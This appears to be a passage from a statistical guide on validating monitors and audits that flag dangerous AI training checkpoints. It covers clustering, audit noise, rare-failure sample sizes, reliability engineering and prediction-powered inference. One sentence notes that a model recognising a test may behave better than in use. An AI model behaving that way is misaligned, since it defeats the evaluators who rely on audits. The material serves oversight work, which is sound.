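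A team could estimate ρ from its own pilot data, but the estimate will be poor if the pilot has few runs. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, an Australian study of general practice, warns of the same problem in surveys with few clusters. It also found that ρ was generally higher for patients' social characteristics than for their illnesses and treatments, so a ρ estimated for one measure may not suit another.

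It is often more useful to ask how large ρ would have to be to overturn the result. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* did this for hospital records without patient identifiers, so nobody could tell which episodes belonged to the same person. The researchers tried values of ρ from 0 to 0.5 and noted where each finding stopped being significant.

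Suppose a monitor catches 95% of 217 failures in 24 runs, and the team wants to claim a sensitivity above 90%. If the checkpoints were independent, the lower end of the Wilson interval would be 91%, and the claim would hold. But a within-run correlation ρ of only 0.07 is enough to reduce the effective sample size to 138 and the lower end to 90%. To make the claim, the team would need good reason to believe that the monitor's misses are almost unrelated within runs.

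### More runs or more prompts per run

Suppose a team wants to estimate the average failure rate across all the runs it might do with a given recipe. It trains R runs and audits each with m prompts. The variance of its estimate is

variance = B²/R + W²/(Rm)

where B² is the variance of the true failure rate between runs, and W² is the variance between prompts within a run. More prompts per run shrink only the second term, while more runs shrink both.

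Say the average failure rate is 10% and the runs' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then B² is 0.0025 and W² is 0.0875. Training a run costs as much as auditing 200 prompts, and the budget equals the cost of auditing 12,000 prompts.

| Runs | Prompts per run | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.61 points |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1.17 points |
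| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.92 points |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 0.97 points |

Ten runs with unlimited prompts would still have a standard error of 1.58 points. The intra-cluster correlation in this example is only 0.028, but with 1,000 prompts per run it produces a design effect of almost 29.

The best number of prompts per run is

m = √((cost of a run / cost of a prompt) × W²/B²)

which comes to 84 here. If a run cost as much as 10,000 prompts, it would be about 590. And if the team is doing the runs anyway for other reasons, it should audit as many of them as it can, with few prompts each.

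Medical surveys make the same trade-off. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, a study of patients in Vermont, used laboratory data from about 121 patients per practice because the data cost little to collect once a practice had joined. Interviews were expensive, so the study included only 14 or 15 per practice.

A run that never goes wrong adds nothing to an estimate of sensitivity, so a team may have to train many more runs than the formula gives. Otherwise, it may have to choose datasets that are likely to cause failures and limit its claim to similar datasets.

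The formula also assumes fresh questions for each run. Most audits put the same questions to every checkpoint, so an unlucky choice of questions affects all runs alike, and adding runs doesn't correct for it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise, as opposed to prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. A graph of audit scores over a training run shows only prediction noise, so a smooth curve may look more trustworthy than it is.

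How much this matters depends on the comparison. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and found that data noise in the difference between their scores was only about a sixth of the prediction noise. Averaging each question's results over five neighbouring checkpoints roughly doubled the strength of the evidence, from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. A team could average audit results in the same way, though this would make it harder to tell when a model turned bad.

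### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap gives a confidence interval without needing a value for ρ. With 24 runs, each repeat draws 24 at random with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. The monitor's sensitivity is then recalculated using all the checkpoints from each drawn run. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method also works when the clusters are not runs. Weng and colleagues resampled whole items because each grader had judged every item eight times.

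The method works poorly with few clusters, because a handful of runs gives a poor estimate of how much runs vary. Even when the run averages follow a bell curve, a 95% interval contains the true value only about 93% of the time with 24 runs, 90% with ten and 85% with five. A simple remedy is to calculate one figure per run and use the t distribution, which widens the interval when there are few runs. With five runs, the standard error is multiplied by 2.78 instead of 1.96.

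Misses that all come from a single run cause a worse problem. If the monitor misses four of 217 failures, all in one run, about 36% of the resamples will leave that run out and show perfect sensitivity. If the monitor misses nothing, the interval has zero width, as it does with the usual formula.

The exact bound for zero misses still works, but the team has to decide what counts as one observation. With 217 independent failures and no misses, the one-sided 95% lower bound on sensitivity is 98.6%. If the monitor tends to catch either every failure in a run or none, each of the 24 runs should be treated as one observation, and the bound falls to 0.05^(1/24), or 88%.

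*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, describes alternatives for regression models, though none can make up for a lack of variation among the runs. It recommends the wild cluster bootstrap in most cases, which keeps every cluster and randomly flips the signs of the clusters' errors instead of redrawing the clusters. When that also fails, randomisation inference can sometimes work. It compares the result with those that other random assignments of the treatment would have produced, so it suits experiments in which the team assigned training methods to runs at random.

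### How often a 72-response audit is wrong

An audit can give the wrong verdict even when its grader makes no mistakes, because it tests only a sample of the model's behaviour. In the audit of the 217 checkpoints, each checkpoint answers each of 72 questions once and counts as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are bad. That takes at least five bad answers (6.9%), since four are only 5.6%.

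If each answer has a chance p of being bad, the probability of a "dangerous" label is

P(dangerous) = 1 − Σ C(72, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁷²⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4

where C(72, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 72.

| True failure rate | Correct label | Chance of a "dangerous" label | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Safe | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 4% | Safe | 16% | 16% |
| 8% | Dangerous | 69% | 31% |
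| 10% | Dangerous | 86% | 14% |
| 12% | Dangerous | 94% | 6% |

Most of the errors occur near the threshold, and any run that turns bad gradually has to pass through that range. The audit also discards refusals, incoherent answers and stray code before it calculates the rate. If it discards 12 answers, four bad answers among the remaining 60 are enough for a "dangerous" label, and a checkpoint with a true rate of 4% gets that label 22% of the time.

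These figures assume that every question is equally risky. If three questions always produced a bad answer and the other 69 never did, every audit would find three bad answers and the label would never change. Real audits fall between these extremes, so on a fixed set of questions the labels are somewhat steadier than the table suggests. A different set of 72 questions might still produce a different label.

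Noisy labels make a good monitor look worse than it is. Suppose half of a team's checkpoints have a true failure rate of 4% and the other half have 8%. A monitor that classified every checkpoint correctly by its true rate would have a measured sensitivity of 81% and a measured specificity of 73% against this audit.

The same noise weakens correlations between predicted and audited rates. If the runs' true rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, even perfect predictions of those rates would have a correlation of only about 0.82 with the results of 72-response audits. A team that required a correlation above 0.9 would reject a monitor that made those predictions.

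### What audit errors do to the monitor's score

The general effect of audit errors is simple to calculate. Let π be the prevalence of true failures, Se and Sp the monitor's true sensitivity and specificity, and a and b the audit's own sensitivity and specificity. The audit labels two kinds of case as failures: true failures that it catches, which are a share πa of all cases, and safe cases that it gets wrong, which are a share (1 − π)(1 − b). If the monitor's errors are unrelated to the audit's, it flags a share Se of the first kind and 1 − Sp of the second. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore

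(πa × Se + (1 − π)(1 − b)(1 − Sp)) / (πa + (1 − π)(1 − b)).

The invented monitor from earlier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 50 of the 1,000 checkpoints it is used on are failures. Suppose the audit has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. It correctly labels 45 failures and wrongly labels 19 safe checkpoints as failures. On average, the monitor flags 40.5 of the 45 and 1.9 of the 19, so its apparent sensitivity is 42.4/64, or 66%. Even a perfect monitor would have an apparent sensitivity of only 70%. If half the checkpoints were failures, the invented monitor's apparent sensitivity would be 88%, because true failures would greatly outnumber the audit's false ones.

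*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example with the same pattern. At 10% prevalence, a reference that is right 90% of the time on both positive and negative cases makes a classifier's sensitivity appear to be 50% when it is actually 80%.

When failures are uncommon, most of this damage comes from the audit's false alarms. Its misses affect measured sensitivity much less, because a missed failure is left out of the calculation. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which the reference test misses half the true cases but never gives a false alarm. The sensitivity of a new test, which is truly 80%, is still measured at 80%, but its measured specificity is too low.

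A useful precaution is therefore to audit every labelled failure a second time with new responses, which adds only 64 audits in the example with 1,000 checkpoints. If the two audits' errors are independent, the repeat removes nearly all of the 19 false failures, keeps about 40 of the 45 real ones, and brings the monitor's apparent sensitivity back to 89%. In practice, borderline checkpoints are the most likely to get a different label the second time, so the result describes the monitor's sensitivity to clear failures.

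The team has to repeat these audits whether or not the monitor flagged the checkpoint. If it rechecks only the cases where the monitor and the audit disagree, the monitor's score can only go up, because some disagreements will turn into agreements and the existing agreements won't be retested.

So far we have assumed that the monitor's errors are independent of the audit's. When the two make the same mistakes, the monitor can look better than it is. In the typhoid example, a correlation of 0.4 between the two tests among true cases raises the new test's apparent sensitivity from 80% to 96%, because the reference test often misses the same cases as the new test, and those cases aren't counted as misses.

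Shared errors could inflate the invented monitor's apparent sensitivity even more. If the five failures it misses are the same five that the audit misses, and its false alarms include all 19 of the audit's, its apparent sensitivity is 100%. With a true sensitivity of 90%, the monitor can have an apparent sensitivity anywhere from 66% to 100%, depending on how far its errors overlap with the audit's.

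The monitor's errors are likely to overlap somewhat with the audit's. A monitor learns from audited checkpoints, so if the grader tends to mark blunt answers as harmful, the monitor may learn to detect bluntness. If the monitor scores transcripts, it can also share the audit's sampling error. When both use the same 72 responses and those happen to be unusually bad, both will indicate a problem. Giving the monitor separate responses prevents this, but it doesn't fix the grader's bias, which needs a different check, such as human grading of a random sample.

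Statistical methods can correct for known audit error rates, but they usually assume that the errors are independent. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several of these methods on simulated data with correlated errors, and all performed poorly.

### How stable single-response verdicts are

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a model's response changes when it gets the same harmful request repeatedly. He gave each of 876 requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times per model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. A grading model then sorted the responses into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance.

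Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one verdict. Part of this variation comes from the three-way scale. When Larsen merged partial compliance with one of the other two categories, the average share of requests with mixed verdicts fell from 25% to 18% or 11%, depending on the category.

He also checked how often a smaller number of responses from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the same verdict as the majority of all its responses. The first column of figures compares these smaller samples with all 20 responses, and the other two columns compare them with the five responses at that temperature.

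| Responses | All temperatures | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | – | – |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – |

Agreement with a fresh set of responses would be somewhat lower than these percentages, because the responses under test also count toward the majority they have to match. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while requests about self-harm hardly varied, so the right number of responses depends on what the audit covers.

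For an audit that estimates a failure rate, an average is a better summary than a majority vote. A prompt that produces a dangerous answer 30% of the time is a serious problem, but a majority vote over many responses would nearly always classify it as safe.

Averaging repeated responses makes the 72-question audit much more reliable. The figures for one response come from the table above, and the others use the same calculation with the same 6% threshold:

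| Responses per question | 4% true rate labelled dangerous | 8% true rate labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | 10% | 11% |
| 10 | Under 1% | 2% |

Ten responses per question cost ten times as much as one, so a team might repeat only the audits whose first result was near the threshold, again without looking at the monitor's result. The team also shouldn't treat the 720 responses as independent observations when calculating a confidence interval for questions of this kind. Miller advises averaging the responses to each question first, then calculating the standard error from the 72 averages.

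Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under study. This applies to running audits at temperature 0, even though Larsen's results show that one response is nearly always enough there. If every question has an 8% chance of a bad answer at the temperature users will see, an audit at temperature 0 may find no bad answers.

Even at temperature 0, verdicts are not perfectly repeatable. Llama gave the same response with all five seeds for 73% of requests, but another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, did so for only 18%. Some of the variation in verdicts came from the grading model, which gave different verdicts for 9 of the 154 requests where Qwen's five responses were identical.

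Graders need repeated runs of their own for this reason. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* recommends having several experts interpret the same medical results, because unreliable readings lower a test's apparent sensitivity and specificity. How much they lower them depends on how well the experts agree. Weng and colleagues ran each safety grader three times on identical input at temperature 0 and found that 0.7% to 6.8% of verdict pairs disagreed. They used the majority verdict as their reference.

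Repeated grading doesn't remove errors that a grader makes consistently. In the same study, rewording the safety policy without changing its meaning altered up to 9.1% more verdicts than running the grader again. Pairs of graders agreed on only 63% to 88% of items. A team that switches graders between fitting its monitor and validating it could therefore see the monitor's score fall even if neither the monitor nor the model has changed.

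## Where the calculations fail for rare failures

Most of the examples so far assume a prevalence of 5% or 1%, but some of the failures that matter most could be much rarer. If a model gives dangerous help on 1 request in 10,000, a service that handles a million requests a day will give such help about 100 times a day, yet a team could audit several thousand items without seeing a single case.

### Too few failures to count

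To claim a sensitivity above 95%, a team must audit at least 59 failures, and the monitor must catch all of them. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, finding 59 failures takes about 590,000 audited items on average. A team that wants a 90% chance of finding 59 needs about 690,000. To allow for one miss, the team needs 93 failures, which takes 930,000 items on average.

Smaller audits support much weaker claims, even if the monitor catches every failure:

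| Audited items | Failures expected | Chance of finding none | Sensitivity the team can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | None |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | Above 5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | Under 0.01% | Above 74% |
| 590,000 | 59 | Practically zero | Above 95% |

Specificity has no such problem, since 10,000 items are enough to measure a specificity of 98% to within 0.3 points either way.

The normal approximation is also inaccurate when failures are rare, because its accuracy depends on the number of failures, not the number of items. If an audit of 10,000 items finds three failures, the usual 95% interval for the failure rate runs from −0.004% to 0.064%, which includes impossible negative rates. The exact interval is 0.006% to 0.088%. When the expected number of failures is one, the usual interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

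These calculations require the team to know the prevalence. If the team plans for 1 in 10,000 but the true figure is 1 in 50,000, then 590,000 items will contain about 12 failures instead of 59. A pilot study doesn't help much, because estimating the prevalence with a standard error of a quarter of its value takes about 16 failures, which means auditing about 160,000 items at 1 in 10,000. The team could instead keep auditing until it has found 59 failures. This guarantees enough failures, but the team can't know in advance how many items it will have to audit.

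### Most flags are false alarms

Suppose a monitor has 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and the team runs it on a million items at the same prevalence.

| | Failure | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 98 | 19,998 | 20,096 |
| Monitor does not flag | 2 | 979,902 | 979,904 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 20,096 flags, 98 (about 0.5%) mark a real failure. At 5% prevalence, 72% of the same monitor's flags would mark real failures.

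Whether this matters depends on what the team does with a flag. If it audits every flagged item, it will find 98 of the 100 failures with about 20,000 audits, while the same number of random audits would find about two. The monitor is therefore very useful for choosing what to audit. But if each item is a training run and the team abandons every flagged run, it will abandon about 204 good runs for each bad one.

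For half of the flags to be real, specificity would have to be about 99.99%. This is one of the easier things to prove at low prevalence, because almost every item is safe. Zero false alarms on about 30,000 safe items would show that specificity is above 99.99%.

The audit has the same problem with false alarms. Suppose a million items include 100 failures. An audit that catches every failure and has a specificity of 99.9% will also wrongly label about 1,000 safe items as failures. If the team treats all 1,100 labels as correct, even a perfect monitor will appear to have a sensitivity of about 9%. Repeating the audits won't remove a grader's consistent errors, so people may have to read all 1,100 items.

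### What a clean audit is worth

An audit for a rare failure will often find nothing, and the team then has to decide how much that tells them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The riskier hypothesis is that the model produces harmful output on a share p of prompts. The safer one is that the share is only rp, where r is usually 0.5 in the paper's examples. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, the ratio is

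Λ₀ = ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))ⁿ.

The team multiplies its prior odds on the riskier hypothesis by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the safer hypothesis.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on AdvBench cuts the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% about fourteenfold (a likelihood ratio of 0.07). For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

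For small p, ln Λ₀ is close to −np(1 − r). To bring the ratio down to a threshold τ, the team therefore needs

n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

prompts with no harmful output. Kaur calculates the exact numbers for r = 0.5:

| What the clean result should do | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the riskier hypothesis | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
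| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row has τ = 1/(L × O₀), where L is how many times as bad it is to release an unsafe model as to delay a safe one, and O₀ is the prior odds of the riskier hypothesis. With even odds and L = 100, τ is 0.01, so the team needs the bottom row.

Solving the formula for the harm rate gives the lowest rate at which clean results can certify safety, about −ln τ / (N(1 − r)), where N is the most prompts the team can run. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Cutting the odds a hundredfold requires a harm rate of at least about 9 in 100,000.

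The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption about budgets, although Kaur presents the result as an impossibility theorem. Running a million prompts would lower each boundary tenfold. The choice of r matters much less, because replacing the safer hypothesis with a completely harmless model only halves the number of prompts needed.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Suppose the 520 prompts produce exactly one harmful output. The likelihood ratio is then

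Λ₁ = (1/r) × ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))ⁿ⁻¹.

Its logarithm is roughly ln(1/r) − np(1 − r), compared with −np(1 − r) for a clean result. The two are the same size, with opposite signs, when

p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)),

which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. Below that rate, one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result. Measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, it carries 1.7 times as much evidence at 0.1% and about 26 times as much at 0.01%.

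Above that rate the clean result is stronger evidence, and Kaur reports that at 1% it carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single harmful output. Both results favour the safer hypothesis at 1%, because the riskier model should have produced about five harmful outputs and the safer one between two and three. With 520 prompts, a single harmful output counts against the model only when p is below about 0.27%, as the paper acknowledges.

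A harmful output that the team can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of producing it, but no number of clean results can prove that the model is incapable of doing so.

### Comparing two models

Teams often want to know whether a new model is safer than the last one, which takes more data. Kaur simulated how often eight safety test sets would detect a halving of a 1% harm rate, using a one-sided 5% test. Power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%:

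| Test set | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Reaching 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. When the harm rate was 8%, half of the test sets had enough power.

The harm rates are assumed, not measured on these test sets, and only the number of prompts differs between sets in the calculation. The percentages therefore don't reflect the quality of the prompts. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so neither measures a harm rate.

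The simulation also treats the two models' results as separate samples, but both models would normally answer the same prompts, and a paired comparison can have more power. In the best case, the safer model fails only on prompts where the riskier one also fails. Five prompts on which only the riskier model fails would then be enough for a significant result, and testing about 1,340 prompts would give 80% power.

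Putting a limit on one model's harm rate is easier than comparing two models. A clean result on 299 prompts is enough to show the rate is below 1%, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time.

Kaur says that the mathematics is elementary and that the bound for zero events dates from 1983. Published harm rates for the most capable models are sparse, so the paper's exact percentages depend on its assumptions. The broader finding that current test sets are large enough for harms at 1 in 100 and much too small for harms at 1 in 10,000 is more robust. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of harm is too rare for current test sets to detect, and leaves open whether tests that adapt to the model's answers could find rare harms with fewer trials.

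### Related items and unrepresentative items

Every figure in the tables above assumes independent prompts. When prompts are related, a risky model has a better chance of passing. Suppose the 520 prompts are 52 requests, each worded in ten ways, and the harm rate is 1%. With independent prompts, the chance of a clean result is 0.5%. If all ten wordings of a request succeed or fail together, the chance is 59%.

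The design effect gives a rough correction, but Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly when failures are rare. The paper's example of unclear reporting is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which described harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that drew a harmful response is 0.3% to 3.1%. But the developers sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate users would see.

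The order of failures can also matter. In an analysis of self-driving cars, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of failures spread out.

Audited items also have to resemble the requests the model will get in use. Suppose one kind of request makes up 1 in 1,000 real requests, and the model fails on 10% of requests of that kind and never on any others. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. If that kind of request is only a tenth as common in the audit, 590,000 items will produce about six failures instead of 59.

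Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to each other and less than 0.06 to the real queries. Most people don't send attack prompts to a chatbot, so this gap is expected and doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than it does in use. More prompts of the same kind won't correct for that.

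### The argument from software reliability

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software in the early 1990s. The requirement that people quoted most often was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how little a test without failures does to establish such a rate. If an observer starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

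t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of no failure in another period as long as the test is therefore only 50%. The same calculation is approximately right for a long series of items. After 590,000 clean items, the chance that the next 10 million will also be clean is under 6%.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, calculates how long the testing would take. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the average wait for a single failure is about 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. One failure is far too few for a reliable estimate.

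They also looked at whether engineers could extrapolate from more common failures. As programmers find and fix bugs, the failure rate falls, and a fitted curve can predict how many more fixes the program needs. For one program, the estimate from the curve was 23 fixes in all, but finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years. A curve that fits well at moderate failure rates may also be wrong at very low ones, where nobody can collect the data to check it.

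Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards is also unreliable unless the safeguards fail independently. If two monitors each miss 2% of failures, and their misses are independent, they will both miss only 0.04%. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Before multiplying the miss rates of two monitors, a team would have to measure how far their misses overlap, which requires failures it doesn't have.

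Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a team can run many copies at once and have another model grade the answers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say that cheaper computing had already made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the judge of correctness can be trusted. They also reject the idea that their earlier paper set a fixed numerical limit on what a team can show, which depends on the system and the available evidence.

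### Using prior evidence

A team that already has good reasons to expect a low failure rate doesn't have to rely on testing alone. Bayesian methods can include those reasons, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When the data contain few or no failures, the result may depend mostly on how the team chose that distribution.

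Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a more cautious approach called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most ε. The method then considers every distribution that is consistent with this belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p, where p is larger than ε, is at least

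θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ),

where θ is the prior confidence. Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, and takes ε to be 1 in 100,000:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean items needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

The standard method, which uses no prior belief, needs about 30,000 audits. A confident team can therefore save nearly three-quarters of them, but a doubtful team needs more than 30,000. A team that started with 95% confidence would need no audits, so the prior needs as much scrutiny as the test.

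*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could make testing self-driving cars feasible. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from checks on simple safety subsystems and from the record of similar systems. Confidence of 90% is harder to justify for a newly trained language model. A good record with earlier models provides only limited support. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, someone who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed ten times out of ten should give it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again, and Littlewood and Strigini consider even that optimistic.

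*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that test results support a claim about the version of the software that was tested. During training, each checkpoint is a new version, so a team can't add up clean audits from successive checkpoints without some evidence about how much the failure rate could have changed between them.

The quality of the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the conservative method to a safety monitor that either allows or blocks a car's planned action. They show that a log that counts errors without separating misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. They also note that a safe outcome after the monitor intervenes doesn't prove that the intervention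 was necessary. Similarly, a team that stops every flagged run never learns which of those runs would have gone wrong, and it needs those cases when failures are rare.

### Using more discriminating tests

A test can also provide more evidence per trial. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign, in which testers adapt their attacks to the model's answers. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the model is risky ninefold. With ordinary prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean results if the harm rate were 0.1% for risky models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, even five unsuccessful campaigns would cut the odds less than ninefold. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends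 on the answers to the earlier ones.

Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, similarly propose that testers of ordinary software watch a program's internal state as well as its outputs. This can catch an error before it affects an output, and so reveal faults that do no harm during the test and would otherwise be missed. They warn that the hard part is deciding which variables to watch and which values should count as wrong.

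A monitor that reads activations relies on the same idea. If it flags 98% of dangerous checkpoints and 2% of safe ones, a single unflagged reading cuts the odds of danger by a factor of 49. That would be as much evidence as thousands of clean audit items provide, but only if the 98% is correct. Kaur recommends measuring such rates on a positive control, a model known to have the problem.

### Inducing failures on purpose

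Using positive controls to make up for a shortage of failures is a form of enrichment. A team might fine-tune models on harmful data, or use prompts known to cause bad behaviour, and collect 59 failures in a few hundred audits instead of 590,000.

Enrichment changes the prevalence, so the team can't use the share of flags that were correct in the study as an estimate for real use. With equal numbers of failures and safe cases, 98% of the flags from the monitor above would be correct, compared with 0.5% at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. The team can easily correct for this by recalculating the share from the study's sensitivity and specificity and the real prevalence.

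Correcting for the spectrum effect is much harder. This is the medical term for a change in a test's accuracy when the mix of cases changes. A test that reliably detects advanced disease may miss early disease, so a study with mostly advanced cases will overstate the test's sensitivity in an ordinary clinic. Similarly, failures that a team induces may be stronger and more uniform than those that arise naturally.

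Suppose a monitor's scores for safe cases follow a bell curve, and the team sets the threshold to flag 2% of them. Induced failures shift the curve far enough for the monitor to catch 98% of them. If natural failures shift it only half as far, the monitor will catch 50% of them. Its specificity will still be 98%, and the team could not detect the problem from the enriched study.

Bertolino and Strigini raise the same objection to estimating a test's power by planting bugs in a program. Planted bugs are usually simple changes to a line or two, which may be realistic for a small procedure. Many failures in large, mature systems come from subtle mismatches between parts of the program, which are hard to imitate. They also note that debugging tends to remove the bugs that cause failures most often, so the remaining ones are harder to detect. Safety training could have a similar effect on a language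 model if it removes the obvious failures first.

A team can make its induced failures more realistic by using different types and strengths, including weak failures, and by comparing them with natural failures from earlier models. The safe cases should include harmless questions about dangerous subjects. Ordinary harmless prompts are easy to tell apart from dangerous ones, so a study that leaves out the harder cases will overstate specificity.

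Even a few natural failures are a useful check, but the team has to find them without the monitor's help, because a search among flagged items would turn up only failures that the monitor had caught. If 1 in 10,000 items is a natural failure, finding five by random sampling takes about 50,000 audits. Five would almost certainly expose a monitor that catches only half of natural failures, because it would catch all five just 3% of the time. A monitor that catches 80% would catch all five about a third of the time. To show that sensitivity to natural failures is above 80%, the team needs 14 of them with no misses, or about 140,000 audits. Importance sampling can reduce the work by auditing riskier items more often and reweighting the results.

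## Using the monitor to shrink the audit

A team can shrink the audit by running the monitor on every item and correcting its estimate of the failure rate with audits of a random sample. This method is called prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have used equivalent estimators since the 1970s.

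The invented monitor, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, flags 14% of checkpoints although only 5% are failures. Suppose the team audits 200 checkpoints at random and finds 10 failures, while the monitor flags 28 of the same 200. In the sample, the monitor's rate is 9 points too high, so the team subtracts 9 points from the overall 14% and gets 5%. In general,

estimate = monitor's average over all items + average of (audit − monitor) over audited items.

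On average, this estimate equals the failure rate that auditing every monitored item would give, however bad the monitor is, as long as the audited items are a random sample of the monitored ones. That rate includes any errors the audit makes.

But an estimate can be correct on average and still be imprecise. On each audited item, the audit minus the monitor is −1 for a false alarm, +1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With 9.5% false alarms and 0.5% misses, the variance of that difference is 0.092, while the variance of the audit's verdicts alone is 0.0475. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the plain average of the 200 audits, so the team would have got a more precise estimate by ignoring the monitor.

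The remedy is to give the monitor a weight, λ:

estimate = audit's average in the sample + λ × (monitor's average over all items − monitor's average in the sample).

The part in brackets shows whether the share of flagged items in the sample differs from the share in the full set. If the sample's share is higher, the sample probably contains too many failures as well, and the estimate should come down a little. With a weight of 0, the estimate doesn't use the monitor, and a weight of 1 gives the first formula.

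To find the best weight, suppose the team has monitored so many items that it knows the overall flag rate, μ, exactly. Each audited item then contributes Y − λ(f − μ), where Y is the audit's verdict and f is the monitor's. If C is the covariance of the two, the variance of each contribution is

σY² − 2λC + λ²σf².

This is smallest when λ = C/σf², which leaves

σY² − C²/σf² = σY²(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between monitor and audit. The team can therefore reach the same precision with a share ρ² fewer audits. For the invented monitor, the best weight is 0.32 and ρ² is 0.25, so it saves a quarter of the audits. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain that this is also the most that any method can save in large samples without introducing bias, if the monitor and audit both give pass-or-fail verdicts and the audited items are a random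 sample.

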